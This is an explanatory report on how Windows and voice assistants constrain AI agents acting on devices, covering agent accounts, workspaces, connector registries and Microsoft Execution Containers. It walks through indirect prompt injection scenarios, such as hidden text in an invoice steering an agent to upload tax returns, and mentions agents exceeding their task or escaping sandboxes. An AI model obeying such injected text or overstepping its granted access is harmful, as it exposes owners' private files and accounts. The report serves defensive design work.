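# Operating-system and voice-assistant safeguards for AI agents acting on devices

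## Why devices need safeguards against the actions of AI agents

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions, whereas an ordinary chatbot only produces answers. On a computer, phone or smart speaker, those actions include opening apps, changing files, sending messages and making bookings. Microsoft, Apple, Google and Amazon all now offer such agents, and each company has had to decide how much an agent may do without asking and what will stop it when it goes wrong. Platform safeguards are limits built into the operating system (Windows, iOS, Android) or the assistant (Siri, Gemini, Alexa+), while app-level safeguards are limits that a developer writes into a single app or agent program.

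A one-sentence request can give an AI agent access to a person's pictures, contacts, messages and online accounts, along with the ability to delete files and write in that person's name. For example, someone might ask an assistant to clear the duplicates out of a photo library and then send the best picture from Saturday to a friend called Anna. The agent has to open the library, read the images to compare them, and have permission to delete them. If the library syncs with an online account, deleting a picture from the phone also removes it from the server. To send the message, the agent needs the address book (there may be two Annas), a messaging app, and the account that app sends from. It will probably also read the recent conversation to see what Anna asked for.

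An AI agent can be given more access than its task requires. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes a preview of Windows in which an agent can ask to read and write in six folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. The owner can allow this every time, allow it case by case or refuse, but the choice applies to all six folders together, so an owner who lets an agent use Pictures also lets it use Documents.

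### What devices already do

For decades, operating systems have separated users from each other and programs from each other. Each person on a shared computer has an account, and the system records which accounts may read or change each file. Each running program has its own memory, which is closed to other programs. A sandbox further limits an app to its own data and whatever else the system has specifically granted it. Phones run ordinary apps in sandboxes by default and show a permission prompt when an app requests access to photos, contacts or the microphone. On Windows, User Account Control prompts for an administrator's consent before a program makes changes that affect the whole machine.

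Operating-system permissions protect users from one another and from apps that exceed their purpose. They work less well when the risky program is acting for the user. A photo app with permission to delete pictures deletes one when somebody presses a button. An AI agent chooses actions itself while the task is running, based on the request and whatever it has read since, and carries them out with the user's authority. If it runs under the user's account, the file system cannot distinguish its deletions from the user's. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, identifies this difficulty. A valid credential shows that the agent may use the photo library, but not that a particular deletion falls within what the user delegated.

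An AI agent can cause harm even without an attacker. For example, its model may mistake two portraits taken in the same minute for duplicates and keep only the one with closed eyes. Microsoft warns that models occasionally hallucinate and produce unexpected output.

### Text that redirects the agent

The worse case is that someone else chooses the agent's action. In indirect prompt injection, instructions hidden in content the agent reads, such as an email, web page or calendar entry, redirect what it does. (In direct injection, the attacker is the person typing.) The owner may never notice the hidden text. Microsoft (2025) gives white letters on a white background and non-printing characters as examples, and adds that images, audio and video can also carry instructions if the model accepts them as input. A photo library is therefore a possible route for an attack, since the agent may read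 text in a picture that someone sends the owner.

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, 2023) gave an early account of the technique and demonstrated it on real products, including the chat feature in Microsoft's Bing. It argues that applications built on language models "blur the line between data and instructions". The developer's instructions, the owner's request and Anna's messages all reach the model as one run of text, from which it predicts the next token (a word or part of one). In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares this with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the data separately, so that the database engine never interprets the data as a command. A language model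 has no such separation inside it, and David C thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be fixed in the same way.

Apple's *Secure your app*, a 2026 talk for developers, distinguishes two ways an injection can do damage. In data poisoning, the attacker changes the details of an action, so that a message the owner meant for their mother goes to the attacker. In action poisoning, the attacker changes which action runs, so that an agent asked to summarize an email instead opens a malicious web page with the email's contents added to the URL.

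A rule that limits the photo errand to deleting pictures and sending one message would stop an injected attempt to open a web page. It would not stop a message from going to the wrong number, because the owner did ask for a message to be sent. Catching that requires checking that the recipient is the person the owner had in mind.

Apple also borrows the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" rule of thumb, which holds that the danger is greatest when an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The photo errand is an ordinary task, yet it meets all three conditions.

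### The confused deputy and least privilege

A form of this problem is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story about a compiler, a program that translates source code, at the timesharing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write in its home directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the company's billing records. The compiler had no way to indicate whether it was using its own authority or the user's for a given request. A program is a confused deputy when an outsider gets it to use authority that the outsider lacks.

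Surapani and colleagues describe prompt injection in these terms, as untrusted content gaining the user's authority. Hardy's remedy only partly carries over to agents. He wanted to give the compiler a separate unforgeable token for each file, called a capability, which both names the file and grants the right to write to it. A user who merely typed the name of the billing file would then not have given the compiler the right to overwrite it. A similar scheme can keep an agent out of folders it doesn't need. But within the access the agent legitimately holds, the model still has no dependable way to tell the owner's wishes from a stranger's text, which is why David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. He advises designing for the worst an attacker could do with direct control of the agent's tools.

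The standard way to limit the damage is least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the access its task needs. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists it among eight principles for designing protection, and the first benefit it gives is limiting the damage from "an accident or error". The rule therefore suits agents that make mistakes as well as agents that have been hijacked. For the photo errand, the agent would have access to only the picture library and one conversation, and only until the errand is over. Microsoft now advises developers to give agents short-lived privileges and to remove them after each use.

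Least privilege still leaves an agent with the permissions its task requires, and those can be enough to do harm. An agent that tidies photos must be able to delete them, so it could delete wedding photos the owner wanted to keep. David C passes on a stricter rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model's privileges drop to those of any party whose information it processes. If this were applied literally, an agent that had read Anna's message could do only what Anna can do on the owner's phone, which is nothing, so it could not reply to her. The rule would suit an agent that sorts mail from strangers far better than one that is supposed to answer friends.

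### Four places for a check

A check on an agent can sit in the model's training and instructions, in the app, in the assistant, or in the operating system.

Checks in the model are meant to make it less likely to obey injected text. Developers train models to prioritize genuine instructions over anything in the data that looks like an instruction, and they write standing instructions that state the same rule. Microsoft's version, Spotlighting, helps the model distinguish untrusted text by putting a random delimiter around it, inserting a special character between its words, or encoding all of it. The instructions tell the model never to obey text marked in this way.

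An app's developer can write a check in ordinary code. Apple's framework for building agents lets a developer attach a function that runs before every tool call, meaning every attempt by the model to use one of the app's functions. If the attached function raises an error, the call doesn't happen, so this is a natural place to ask the owner for confirmation before an action goes ahead. But the check protects only that developer's app, and the errand with the photos involves at least two apps.

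The owner's request, the content the agent has read and the proposed action all pass through the assistant, whichever app it is operating, so the assistant is the best place to check the action against the request. Apple runs this kind of check before Siri performs an action offered by an app, and asks for confirmation when it rates the risk as high.

The operating system is the lowest layer, and it can block the agent's access to a file, network address or app regardless of the model's output. Such limits are called containment. The operating system also has the least information about the purpose of an action. For example, a file permission can keep the agent out of the Documents folder, but it can't determine which contact named Anna the owner meant.

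Safeguards in these places give different kinds of assurance, which Microsoft defines most clearly. A probabilistic safeguard makes an attack less likely but may miss some instances, while a deterministic one guarantees by design that a particular attack will fail, even if the system contains a language model that behaves unpredictably. Spotlighting and classifiers that scan incoming text for signs of injection are probabilistic, while file permissions are deterministic. When the researcher Johann Rehberger showed that an injection could smuggle data out through the web address of an image, Microsoft responded with a deterministic safeguard that blocked this route without trying to detect every malicious text.

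Vendors and others widely agree that deterministic safeguards should be the main protection. Apple tells developers to start with them because their guarantees are easier to audit. Google (2025) advocates combining deterministic controls with defences that rely on a model's reasoning, and Google Cloud puts policy enforcement in the first layer of that hybrid. OpenAI asks that policy controls remain effective when agents are "mistaken or misaligned". David C, who does not sell an agent, reaches the same view. The companies are describing their own products and designs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a test would be.

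The word "deterministic" can also overstate the protection. The guarantee covers only a particular attack. For example, an agent with no access to the web can still put private data in a message to a contact. A confirmation is only partly deterministic. The software can guarantee that the prompt appears and that nothing happens without a tap, but the person who taps may not have read the prompt.

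### What counts as a security boundary

Even a hard limit depends on the vendor's willingness to repair it. Microsoft's published criteria for fixing reported flaws in Windows define a security boundary as a logical separation between the code and data of domains with different levels of trust. Microsoft intends to issue a fix or guidance if a flaw violates the goal or intent of a security boundary or security feature and is severe enough. Otherwise, it leaves the flaw for a later version of Windows, though it allows exceptions. In practice, a security boundary is a separation that the vendor promises to defend, so a way through it counts as a vulnerability.

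The list of boundaries includes several of the protections described above. One user cannot access another user's data without authorisation, one logon session cannot tamper with another, one process cannot read another's memory, and a program inside the AppContainer sandbox cannot access anything outside it. Microsoft also promises to defend file access controls, which it classes as a security feature. Nothing counts as a boundary unless Microsoft names it as one.

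Microsoft does not count some Windows protections as security boundaries, though ordinary users may assume they are. It classes User Account Control as "defense in depth", meaning that it helps, but a way around it will not by default get a fix. An older Microsoft page, *Definition of a Security Vulnerability*, says that bypassing the version of the prompt administrators see is not a vulnerability, because the prompt is not a boundary. Microsoft also classes Controlled Folder Access as defense in depth, although users might expect it to keep a folder of photos safe, since it guards chosen folders against apps that may be malicious.

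The company reasons that bypassing such a feature poses no direct risk by itself, because an attacker must first get through a real boundary or trick somebody. That argument is weaker for agents. An agent running under the owner's account is already on the same side of the user boundary as the owner's files, and an injected instruction can make it misuse them without exploiting a flaw in Windows or fooling a person.

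### What can be undone

The harm from a missed attack or a mistake depends on whether anyone can reverse it. Moving pictures between albums on the device is easy to undo, and so is deleting one if a backup still has a copy. A message sent to the wrong person cannot be undone, because they may have read it before the sender removes it. A picture deleted from an online photo account can be recovered only if the company running the server has kept it and lets the owner restore it.

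Researchers classify actions by reversibility in slightly different ways. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) counts an action as irreversible whenever the software running the agent cannot restore the earlier state on its own, so it puts deleting a file from somebody else's server in the same class as sending an email. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which covers agents that operate apps through their screens, has a middle class of "compensatable" actions, whose effects persist but can be offset by a further step, such as a cancellation sent after a mistaken notice. According to *Parallax* (2026), a system can save the state of things under its own control before a destructive step and roll back afterwards. An operating system could, for example, copy a folder before the agent changes it. But irreversible actions on outside services, such as sending a message, have to be checked beforehand,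 and the paper calls for a human to approve them.

Even on the device, an undo command may not fully reverse an agent's action. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes, from no effect to irreversible. It counts a restoration as exact only if the earlier state was fully recorded, the person or program restoring it already has the right to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider saw or acted on the change in between. Sorting real tools into these classes proved hard. When one of the two authors rated 148 tools with the help of AI suggestions, 75 of the ratings matched the project's draft labels.

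The experiments with files are more informative than the labels. An agent edited a document, someone else added to a different paragraph, and the experimenters then undid the agent's edit by restoring the saved copy. In all four versions of the test, this also deleted the later addition. A merge that compared the versions preserved the addition, but it left the file unchanged when both edits fell on the same line. The experiments show that a simple rollback can destroy good work, but because the files were small and synthetic, they don't show how often it would.

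## Windows: separate accounts and a separate workspace for agents

In October 2025, Microsoft proposed giving each agent its own user account instead of letting it act under its owner's account, where Windows cannot tell the two apart. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) compares sharing files with an agent to sharing them with family or coworkers.

Copilot Actions, an experimental part of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, was the first agent to use the design. It opens desktop and web apps and clicks, types and scrolls in them. According to Microsoft's *Copilot on Windows* (2025), it began to reach Windows Insiders, the volunteers who test unfinished versions of Windows, on 17 November 2025, everywhere except the European Economic Area. Suggested tasks included sorting vacation photos, organizing the Downloads folder and extracting information from a PDF.

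### Turning the setting on

Windows can create an agent account and an agent workspace only after an administrator turns on "Experimental agentic features" on the AI components page of the Settings app. The setting is off by default and has no AI capabilities of its own. Turning it on enables it for every user of the device, so a parent who wants to try Copilot Actions on the family computer also enables the feature for the children.

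The agent account is a standard account, without administrator rights. The agent opens and uses apps under this account, so Windows can apply different rules to the agent and its owner, and can record which of them did what. When an agent gains access to a folder, the change appears in the folder's access control list, the record of which accounts may use it. Permissions given to one agent don't pass to another.

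The agent workspace is a separate Windows session. A session holds the programs and windows of one sign-in, and Windows has long been able to keep several open at once, as when a second person signs in without the first signing out. When the owner gives Copilot Actions a task, Copilot takes a few moments to create a desktop in the agent's session, then works there while the owner continues in their own. The owner can watch the agent, review its actions so far, or take over. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) lists the desktop, clipboard and input devices among the things that sessions do not share. This separation makes it harder for an agent to type into the owner's windows or put a fake window in front of them.

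Known bugs in the preview show that Windows treats the agent as another user. Microsoft warns that if someone shuts down the PC during a Copilot Actions conversation, Windows may display the message "Someone else is still using this PC." On some company machines, profiles for agents that were no longer present remained in the folder that holds human users' profiles.

Microsoft says it runs the agent in a session instead of a virtual machine because a session is more efficient for common operations. The news site Windows Latest compared the workspace with Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine that comes with Windows. Sandbox has its own kernel (the core of an operating system), has no access to personal files, and deletes everything when it closes. A session shares the kernel with the rest of the machine, so a kernel flaw would give the agent a more direct way out. However, an agent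 in Sandbox could not do tasks that require personal files, such as tidying the Downloads folder.

Microsoft's October 2025 announcement describes the workspace as "built on recognized security boundaries" that the company will defend under its usual criteria for fixing flaws, a promise it does not make for many other Windows protections. Microsoft's list of boundaries includes the separations between users and between sessions. If an agent found a way to read files that nobody had shared with its account, Microsoft should treat that as a vulnerability, but an agent that misused files its owner did share would not have crossed any boundary.

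### What the agent can reach

Most of a person's files are in their user profile, the folder under C:\Users that has their name. An agent account has only limited access there, but it can get read and write access to six personal folders, including Documents and Downloads. Windows keeps track of where these "known folders" are, so an agent can still get access to Documents even if the owner has moved it to another drive.

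Outside the profile, the agent can open any folder that is open to all authenticated users, meaning everyone who has signed in with an account. Microsoft's example is the public profile, which people use to share files on one PC. A folder created directly on the C: drive, such as C:\Projects, usually inherits permissions that let every authenticated user change its contents, so an agent may be able to edit files there without a prompt. The agent can also run any app installed for all users. To limit this, an owner can install apps for particular users or only for the agent.

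The rules for the six folders changed during the preview. In build 26220.7262, released to Insiders in November 2025, turning on the setting let Windows grant agents read and write access to the folders when they needed it, and an owner who objected had to turn the whole feature off. Preview builds from 26100.7344 onwards (the digits after the dot show which build is later) prompt the owner by default when an agent requests access to the folders. Each agent also has its own settings page, where the owner chooses between "Allow always", "Ask every time" and "Never allow".

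This is an improvement, because an owner can now allow one agent access and refuse another. But the choice still covers all six folders, and the owner can't grant read-only access or access that expires when the job is done.

### A hijacked agent in the Downloads folder

Suppose an owner asks Copilot Actions to sort the files in Downloads by subject, and one of them is an invoice from a stranger. The invoice contains hidden text telling the agent to find the owner's tax returns and upload them to a website. Windows prompts the owner for access to the folders, and the owner accepts because the agent can't do the job without it. The agent opens the invoice to identify its subject, and the model follows the hidden instructions. The agent's account then limits what it can do, roughly as follows.

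| Location | Can the agent read it? | Can the agent change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads, Documents, Desktop, Pictures, Music, Videos | Yes | Yes |
| The public profile and other folders open to all authenticated users | Yes | Where the folder lets all users write |
| The rest of the owner's profile, including saved credentials and app settings | Not by default | Not by default |
| Other people's profiles | Not unless they have shared files | Not unless they have shared files |
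| Windows itself and installed programs | Mostly | No, because this takes administrator rights |
| The owner's open windows and clipboard | No | No |

The agent can read a tax return in Documents. The owner's consent doesn't prevent this, because the owner gave it before the agent opened the invoice, and it covered Documents as well as Downloads. The workspace doesn't cut the agent off from the internet either. Copilot Actions is meant to work with web applications, and Microsoft's instructions for developers list internet access among the things a program in an agent session can have. So the agent can read the return and send it over the internet without breaking any rule that Windows enforces.

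A hijacked agent could also do damage on the PC. Its write access to the six folders lets it overwrite documents and presumably delete them, since sorting files means removing them from their old locations. It could also put a malicious program on the Desktop or replace a shortcut there. If the owner later double-clicked either one, the malicious program would run under the owner's account, bypassing the separation between the two accounts.

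The separate account still protects a good deal. An agent running as the owner could also have taken browser sign-ins and saved passwords, read every other folder in the profile, and sent keystrokes to open windows. An attacker with someone's passwords can do harm for months. But many people keep their most important or private files in the six folders, where protection depends on the model ignoring the hidden text, Copilot Actions pausing to ask, or the owner watching closely enough to step in. Microsoft asks testers to monitor the agent's work closely, which reduces the benefit of having it work in the background.

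### Agent connectors and the on-device registry

Agents can also act without clicking through windows. An agent connector is a program that lets agents use an app's functions, such as listing the details of a file or changing a system setting. Connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in late 2024. Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025) announced a public preview of the Windows on-device registry, a catalogue where agents can find the connectors on a PC, along with built-in connectors for File Explorer and System Settings.

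When Microsoft first set out its plans for MCP on Windows, it listed its reasons for not letting agents call any connector they found. An agent with the user's full privileges may leak passwords or access tokens. A badly written or hostile connector may expose dangerous functions, which Microsoft calls tool poisoning. Many developers produce connectors quickly with little security review, and an unvetted public catalogue could distribute malware.

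The registry returns only connectors that come in a signed package and whose developers have declared the minimum capabilities each connector needs. Windows gets the owner's permission before an agent uses a connector. Each call then passes through a proxy, which verifies the calling program, applies the permissions and logs the exchange. The connector runs in a separate session under an agent account, so by default it has no access to the owner's files, credentials or open windows.

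Researchers at the security company Origin independently took the registry's code apart. Origin's *ODR* (2026) reports that the connector did run under a new account in its own session, and that this account was no different from any other user's. Before a call goes ahead, the registry collects the calling program's name and certificate, and it rejects a few programs outright, including the Command Prompt and PowerShell. It stores the owner's answer in a database, and if the answer was "always allow", later calls pass the access check without asking again. Windows also logs each decision, with the program, the connector and the outcome. Origin judged the system "still very much in its infancy". Its analysis supports Microsoft's description of the architecture but does not report an attempt to defeat the checks.

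A weakness is that when the owner grants file access to the host app (the program they are talking to), every connector that app uses gets the same access, according to Microsoft's instructions. For example, a chat app might use both the File Explorer connector and a weather connector from an unknown developer. If the owner approves file access so that the app can find a report, the weather connector can read the same files and could send them over its internet connection. The proxy would record calls to the weather connector, but the connector's permission to read the files would be valid.

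Developers can also avoid the containment. Connectors in the MCP bundle format cannot run in the agent session, but a Windows setting named "Reduce protections for agent connectors", intended for testing, lets them run with more access. Origin also points out that registering a connector with Windows is optional. An agent program that connects to its tools directly gets none of the registry's protection.

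### Microsoft's principles and what the preview enforces

Under the security principles Microsoft published with its agent features, an agent must never have more rights than the person who started it, and its privileges should be "granular, specific and time bound". The preview meets the first requirement, since a standard account has no administrator rights. It falls well short of the second, because one decision covers six folders and the "always" option has no end date. In its October 2025 announcement, Microsoft promised that an agent would get only the resources its owner explicitly permitted, but also said that Copilot Actions would have access to known folders such as Documents during the preview. Consent prompts added later partly resolved this inconsistency.

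Another stated goal is that users approve "all queries for user data as well as actions taken". Windows prompts for access to folders and connectors, and Microsoft promised in November 2025 that it would always do so the first time an agent requests something sensitive. But permission to open a folder is different from approval of what the agent does inside it. For sensitive steps, Microsoft wrote only that Copilot Actions "may request additional user approval". This is an app-level safeguard, so it depends on the agent program recognizing that a step is sensitive. Taken literally, the goal would require 300 approvals to sort 300 downloads, and people who get that many prompts could start accepting them unread. Microsoft's principles also include a more practical version, in which the owner approves a plan of several steps as a whole, but this wouldn't catch an instruction the agent encounters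 after the owner approves the plan.

Microsoft also wants agents to produce logs that Windows can check against a tamper-evident record, one in which any later change leaves a trace. The separate account partly meets this goal, because an action under the agent's name cannot be mistaken for the owner's. Company administrators can read event logs that cover connector calls, errors and registry changes, but Microsoft's description of these logs does not mention a way to detect tampering. For a home user, the more useful record is probably Copilot's own list of what it did, which the agent's developer supplies.

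Microsoft presents much of this as unfinished. It has said it will add more granular controls before general release and stricter rules for agent accounts in later versions. A more lasting limit is that the October 2025 announcement requires developers to meet the principles "to make use of new agentic capabilities in Windows". An agent written as an ordinary Windows program, running under the owner's account, doesn't need those capabilities.

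### The press and Microsoft's response

Criticism in November 2025 focused on folder access. Windows Latest turned on the setting in build 26220.7262, reported that agents would get read and write access to personal folders, and called the workspace a "potential security disaster". The site also reported that the workspace did not work yet, so it based its judgement on the permissions and Microsoft's own warnings. PC Gamer linked the folder access to the Windows president's remark a few days earlier that Windows was "evolving into an agentic OS".

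Critics drew much of their material from Microsoft itself. On its support page, Microsoft warns that prompt injection can lead to stolen data or installed malware, and recommends that people understand the security implications before enabling an agent. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Highlights Security Risks Introduced by New Agentic AI Feature* focuses on that warning but also lists Microsoft's safeguards: the feature is off by default, agents have their own accounts, and their access to folders is restricted.

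Pavan Davuluri, the head of Windows, was replying to an earlier wave of complaints about the "agentic" direction of Windows, and did not address any of this. He acknowledged inconsistent dialogs and a poor experience for power users, and said that Microsoft cares deeply about developers. The consent prompt for each agent addresses the folder criticism better. Microsoft announced it on 18 November 2025, one day after Copilot Actions began to reach testers, so it was probably in development before the articles appeared.

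The critics were right about the November build, in which one switch gave every agent that used the workspace access to six folders. Windows Sandbox, to which the workspace has been compared, is safer but would not do the same job. A fairer comparison is with an agent that runs under the owner's account, and the workspace is clearly safer than that. A stronger criticism, which the coverage mostly left out, is that an agent can have access to private files and the internet at the same time.

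### Where the workspace stands in late 2026

Neither the agent workspace nor Copilot Actions on local files seems to have been generally released under its original name. In January 2026, Windows Latest (2026) reported that Microsoft was promoting the workspace to developers on X while the switch was still only in preview builds. In March, Origin still needed the experimental setting to use the registry. In June, Microsoft's support page still described the setting as a preview, and Microsoft still marks its registry documentation as covering a prerelease product.

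In June 2026 Microsoft carried this design into a newer technology, Microsoft Execution Containers, which lets developers specify what an agent may access and has Windows enforce those limits. One option, session isolation, again gives the agent a separate session and its own user account, and Windows attributes everything the agent does to that account. Microsoft said the first release would support only non-interactive sessions, so it could not yet replace a workspace in which Copilot clicks through apps on its own desktop. Microsoft's developer website reflects the same shift. *The secure, open platform for AI and agents* presented the agent workspace by name, while the newer *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes a range of containers from process isolation to session containers. *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reports that the containers were generally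 available by October.

At its Ignite conference in November 2026, Microsoft brought back Copilot's file tasks as "local actions", with which Copilot will find, move, copy and rename files on request. One example, as before, is clearing out a crowded Downloads folder, according to Vesti.bg's *Copilot става персонален и умен помощник в Windows* (2026), which lists the feature as not yet released. Dinheiro Vivo's *Copilot ganha ‘mãos’ no Windows e Microsoft aperta controlo financeiro dos agentes* (2026) adds that the feature will need a Copilot+ PC, a computer with a processor for running AI models locally. It covers the file actions and the isolation containers as separate announcements, so it is unclear whether Copilot will sort the files under its own account or the owner's.

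## Windows: Microsoft Execution Containers and policies the system enforces

Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) let a developer list the files, network destinations and parts of the screen that an agent may use, and the operating system blocks everything else. An MXC policy can cover a single command, whereas an agent account gives an agent one set of permissions for all its tasks. MXC is a software development kit (SDK), a library that developers build into their programs, so it protects people only if the maker of an agent uses it.

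### A policy for one task

Microsoft's October 2026 post, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, gives the example of a coding agent that has to update a website. The agent needs to read and change the site's source files. It may also need to read the live server's configuration to understand how the site runs there, but it has no reason to change that configuration. It might still decide that changing it is the fastest way to finish, and break the site.

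Developers write the policy in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. A simplified policy for the website task, using field names from the sample code in Microsoft's public repository, would look like this:

```json
{
  "filesystem": {
    "readwritePaths": ["C:\\Work\\website"],
    "readonlyPaths": ["C:\\Work\\server-config", "C:\\Program Files\\nodejs"]
  },
  "network": { "allowOutbound": false },
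  "timeoutMs": 600000
}
```

The agent may change files in the website folder. It may read but not change the server configuration and the folder of Node.js, which it uses to build the site. It may not open outbound connections, and it has ten minutes to finish. A policy can also control access to the clipboard and the display, and whether the program may open windows.

Suppose the agent writes a script that changes the home page. The agent program passes the script and the policy to MXC, which starts the script in a container that matches the policy. When the script tries to open the home page for writing, Windows allows it because the website folder is on the read-write list, and the script saves its change. The script then tries to open the server's configuration file for writing. The container has only read access to that folder, so Windows returns an error and the file stays unchanged.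 The agent can report the failure or try another method, but any other script it runs in the container will have the same restriction. MXC also prevents the agent from loosening the policy.

The result would be the same if the agent had misunderstood its task or obeyed a hidden instruction, because Windows checks only which program made the request and what it requested. Without a container, an agent calling PowerShell or Python can use anything its account can reach, as IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox* notes.

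The simplest kind of container on Windows builds on the AppContainer sandbox. Windows opens a file for a program in an AppContainer only if the file's permissions allow both the user's account and the container. Origin read through MXC's source code in June 2026 and found that MXC also uses job objects to restrict access to the user interface. Job objects are a Windows feature that applies common limits to a group of running programs.

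### Types of container

Developers use the same policy format for several types of container, which differ in how much they separate and how many resources they need.

| Container | What it separates | Best suited to | Costs and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | One program or piece of generated code, from files and network addresses outside the policy | Running an agent's code quickly | The lightest type, but it stays in the owner's session and shares the Windows kernel |
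| Session | A whole agent, with its own account, desktop, clipboard and input devices | Long tasks and work in apps with windows | Heavier, and available only on Windows |
| Linux | Linux programs, in a container run by the Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL) | Software development with Linux tools | Requires WSL |
| Micro-virtual-machine | A small virtual machine, kept apart by the processor's virtualization hardware | Sensitive data and untrusted code | Needs more resources and management, and is still experimental |

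A process container can start, run one command and close, which suits a coding agent that runs many short scripts. Process containers also work on Macs, where MXC relies on Apple's Seatbelt sandbox, and on Linux, where it relies on Bubblewrap. Windows doesn't enforce the policies on those machines.

A session container takes longer to set up and can stay open between commands. It closely resembles the agent workspace, but Microsoft's first release was not going to include an interactive desktop. By October, Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* described session containers with a graphical environment where agents can use apps. This removes an important reason why MXC could not replace the workspace.

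The Linux type is built on a feature that lets Windows run Linux containers without extra software and that reached public preview in late June, according to Microsoft's *WSL container is now available for public preview* (2026). This type suits developers whose compilers and other tools were made for Linux.

Microsoft says it is adding micro-virtual-machines because language models are getting better at escaping sandboxes. Process containers, session containers and the agent workspace all share the Windows kernel. A micro-virtual-machine has its own kernel, and an agent that broke it would still have to get past the hypervisor, the software that keeps virtual machines apart. Microsoft recommends micro-virtual-machines for the riskiest work, but they are the least finished type of container. For now, a company can run an agent on a rented PC in Microsoft's cloud, where a hijacked agent would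 damage a disposable machine instead of someone's own computer.

### Finding out what an agent needs

Developers rarely know in advance every file a task will access. For example, a build tool may read a settings file in an unexpected place, and an agent that can't open the file may get stuck. MXC has three modes to help with this.

In enforcement mode, the container blocks whatever the policy doesn't allow. Learning mode blocks the same operations but also records each refusal in a report, which the developer can use to add missing permissions. In permissive mode, MXC allows the operations and records what it would have blocked. Windows' other protections still apply, so an agent in permissive mode can't open another user's private files. According to Clubic, MXC produces these reports only for process containers on Windows.

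Jeroen Burgerhout, who writes about managing Windows PCs in companies, thinks permissive and learning modes deserve more attention. In *Microsoft Ignite 2026*, Burgerhout (2026) sums up the approach as "Audit first, block later", because administrators don't want to discover on the first day that they have blocked something a developer's tool needs.

In learning mode, an agent may stop at the first missing file and leave a short report, so developers will be tempted to use permissive mode to get the whole list at once. But if the agent reads a hidden instruction to take private files during that run, the policy won't stop it. The report will then list those files alongside the ones the task needed, and a developer who copies the whole list into the policy will allow the same theft in every later run. Developers can avoid this by using permissive mode on a test machine with nothing private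 on it and checking each entry before they allow it.

### From a preview to a finished product

Microsoft introduced MXC as an early preview at its Build conference in June 2026. The MXC repository that month carried a warning that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently", because in some known cases the SDK generated policies that were too permissive. A copy of the repository from August still had the warning.

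Crabbox's *Microsoft Execution Containers Provider*, the manual for a tool that runs commands inside MXC, repeated the warning, telling users not to treat it as a production security boundary yet. Origin did the same, and described its own work as a study of how Microsoft built the isolation, "not whether it holds".

The preview also lacked some of the limits Microsoft had announced. In June, Microsoft wrote that process isolation would restrict access to network domains outside the policy. But in both June and August, its repository listed blocking outbound connections and filtering by host as not yet supported on Windows, so the network line in the policy above was not a reliable safeguard on a Windows PC that summer. Developers could still send traffic through a proxy, an intermediary that can filter it. Windows also didn't yet support denied paths, which would let a developer give the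 agent access to a folder but block one of its subfolders.

On 7 October 2026, Microsoft made MXC generally available on Windows 11. Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026) lists process, session and Linux containers in the release. Session and Linux containers had been experimental in August, when session containers also needed a test version of Windows. Micro-virtual machines remained experimental.

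### Whether MXC is a security boundary

General availability means that Microsoft considers a product ready for everyday use. It doesn't by itself make MXC a security boundary, which Microsoft would promise to defend. The October post calls MXC a "managed execution boundary" and describes the container as "designed to prevent" a forbidden change, but neither phrase commits Microsoft to defending it as a security boundary.

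Microsoft had said it would fix the overly permissive policies before a wider release, so it presumably believes it has. But it is unclear whether Microsoft has withdrawn the warning for the released version, or for which types of container. Until Microsoft clarifies this, it seems safest to treat MXC as a strong limit on accidents but a less certain limit on a determined attacker.

The parts underneath MXC have a clearer status, because AppContainer, user accounts and sessions are all on Microsoft's list of boundaries. If a script in a process container used a flaw in AppContainer to read a file outside the container, Microsoft would probably treat that as a vulnerability. But if the script could read the file because MXC had turned a narrow policy into overly broad permissions, AppContainer would have worked correctly and the script would have broken no boundary on the list. The preview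 warning described this second kind of failure, so Microsoft's promises about the older features don't fully make up for the lack of one about MXC.

### What Windows does and doesn't enforce

Microsoft's claim that Windows enforces the limits is accurate for programs inside a container on a Windows PC, unless the container is in permissive mode. The claim doesn't specify how much of an agent is inside. A developer can put the code the model writes, a plugin, a tool, the harness (the program that runs the model and passes its requests to tools) or the whole agent in a container.

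Microsoft's developer site describes a setup in which a coding agent runs in the user's own session, while its tool calls and the code it executes can run inside containers. An agent program outside the container has all the user's access. If it edits a file with one of its own functions, instead of starting a contained program to do so, Windows treats this as an ordinary edit by the user and allows it.

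GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, was one of the first agents to adopt MXC. Microsoft says the agent uses process isolation to restrict the code it generates and runs. That description doesn't cover the built-in tools that open and edit files directly. If those tools run in Copilot's main program, Copilot itself has to check each file against the policy. A mistake in this app-level check could let the agent change a forbidden file without Windows blocking it. The policy would then restrict direct edits less reliably than it restricts scripts.

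A company choosing an agent therefore learns little from a claim that it "supports MXC". The company needs to know which parts of the agent run inside the container and whether the main program can still access files directly. Putting the whole agent in a container would give a much stronger guarantee, but the agent would lose access to anything the policy left out. This is probably why developers of interactive tools prefer to contain only the code.

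### Which agents use it

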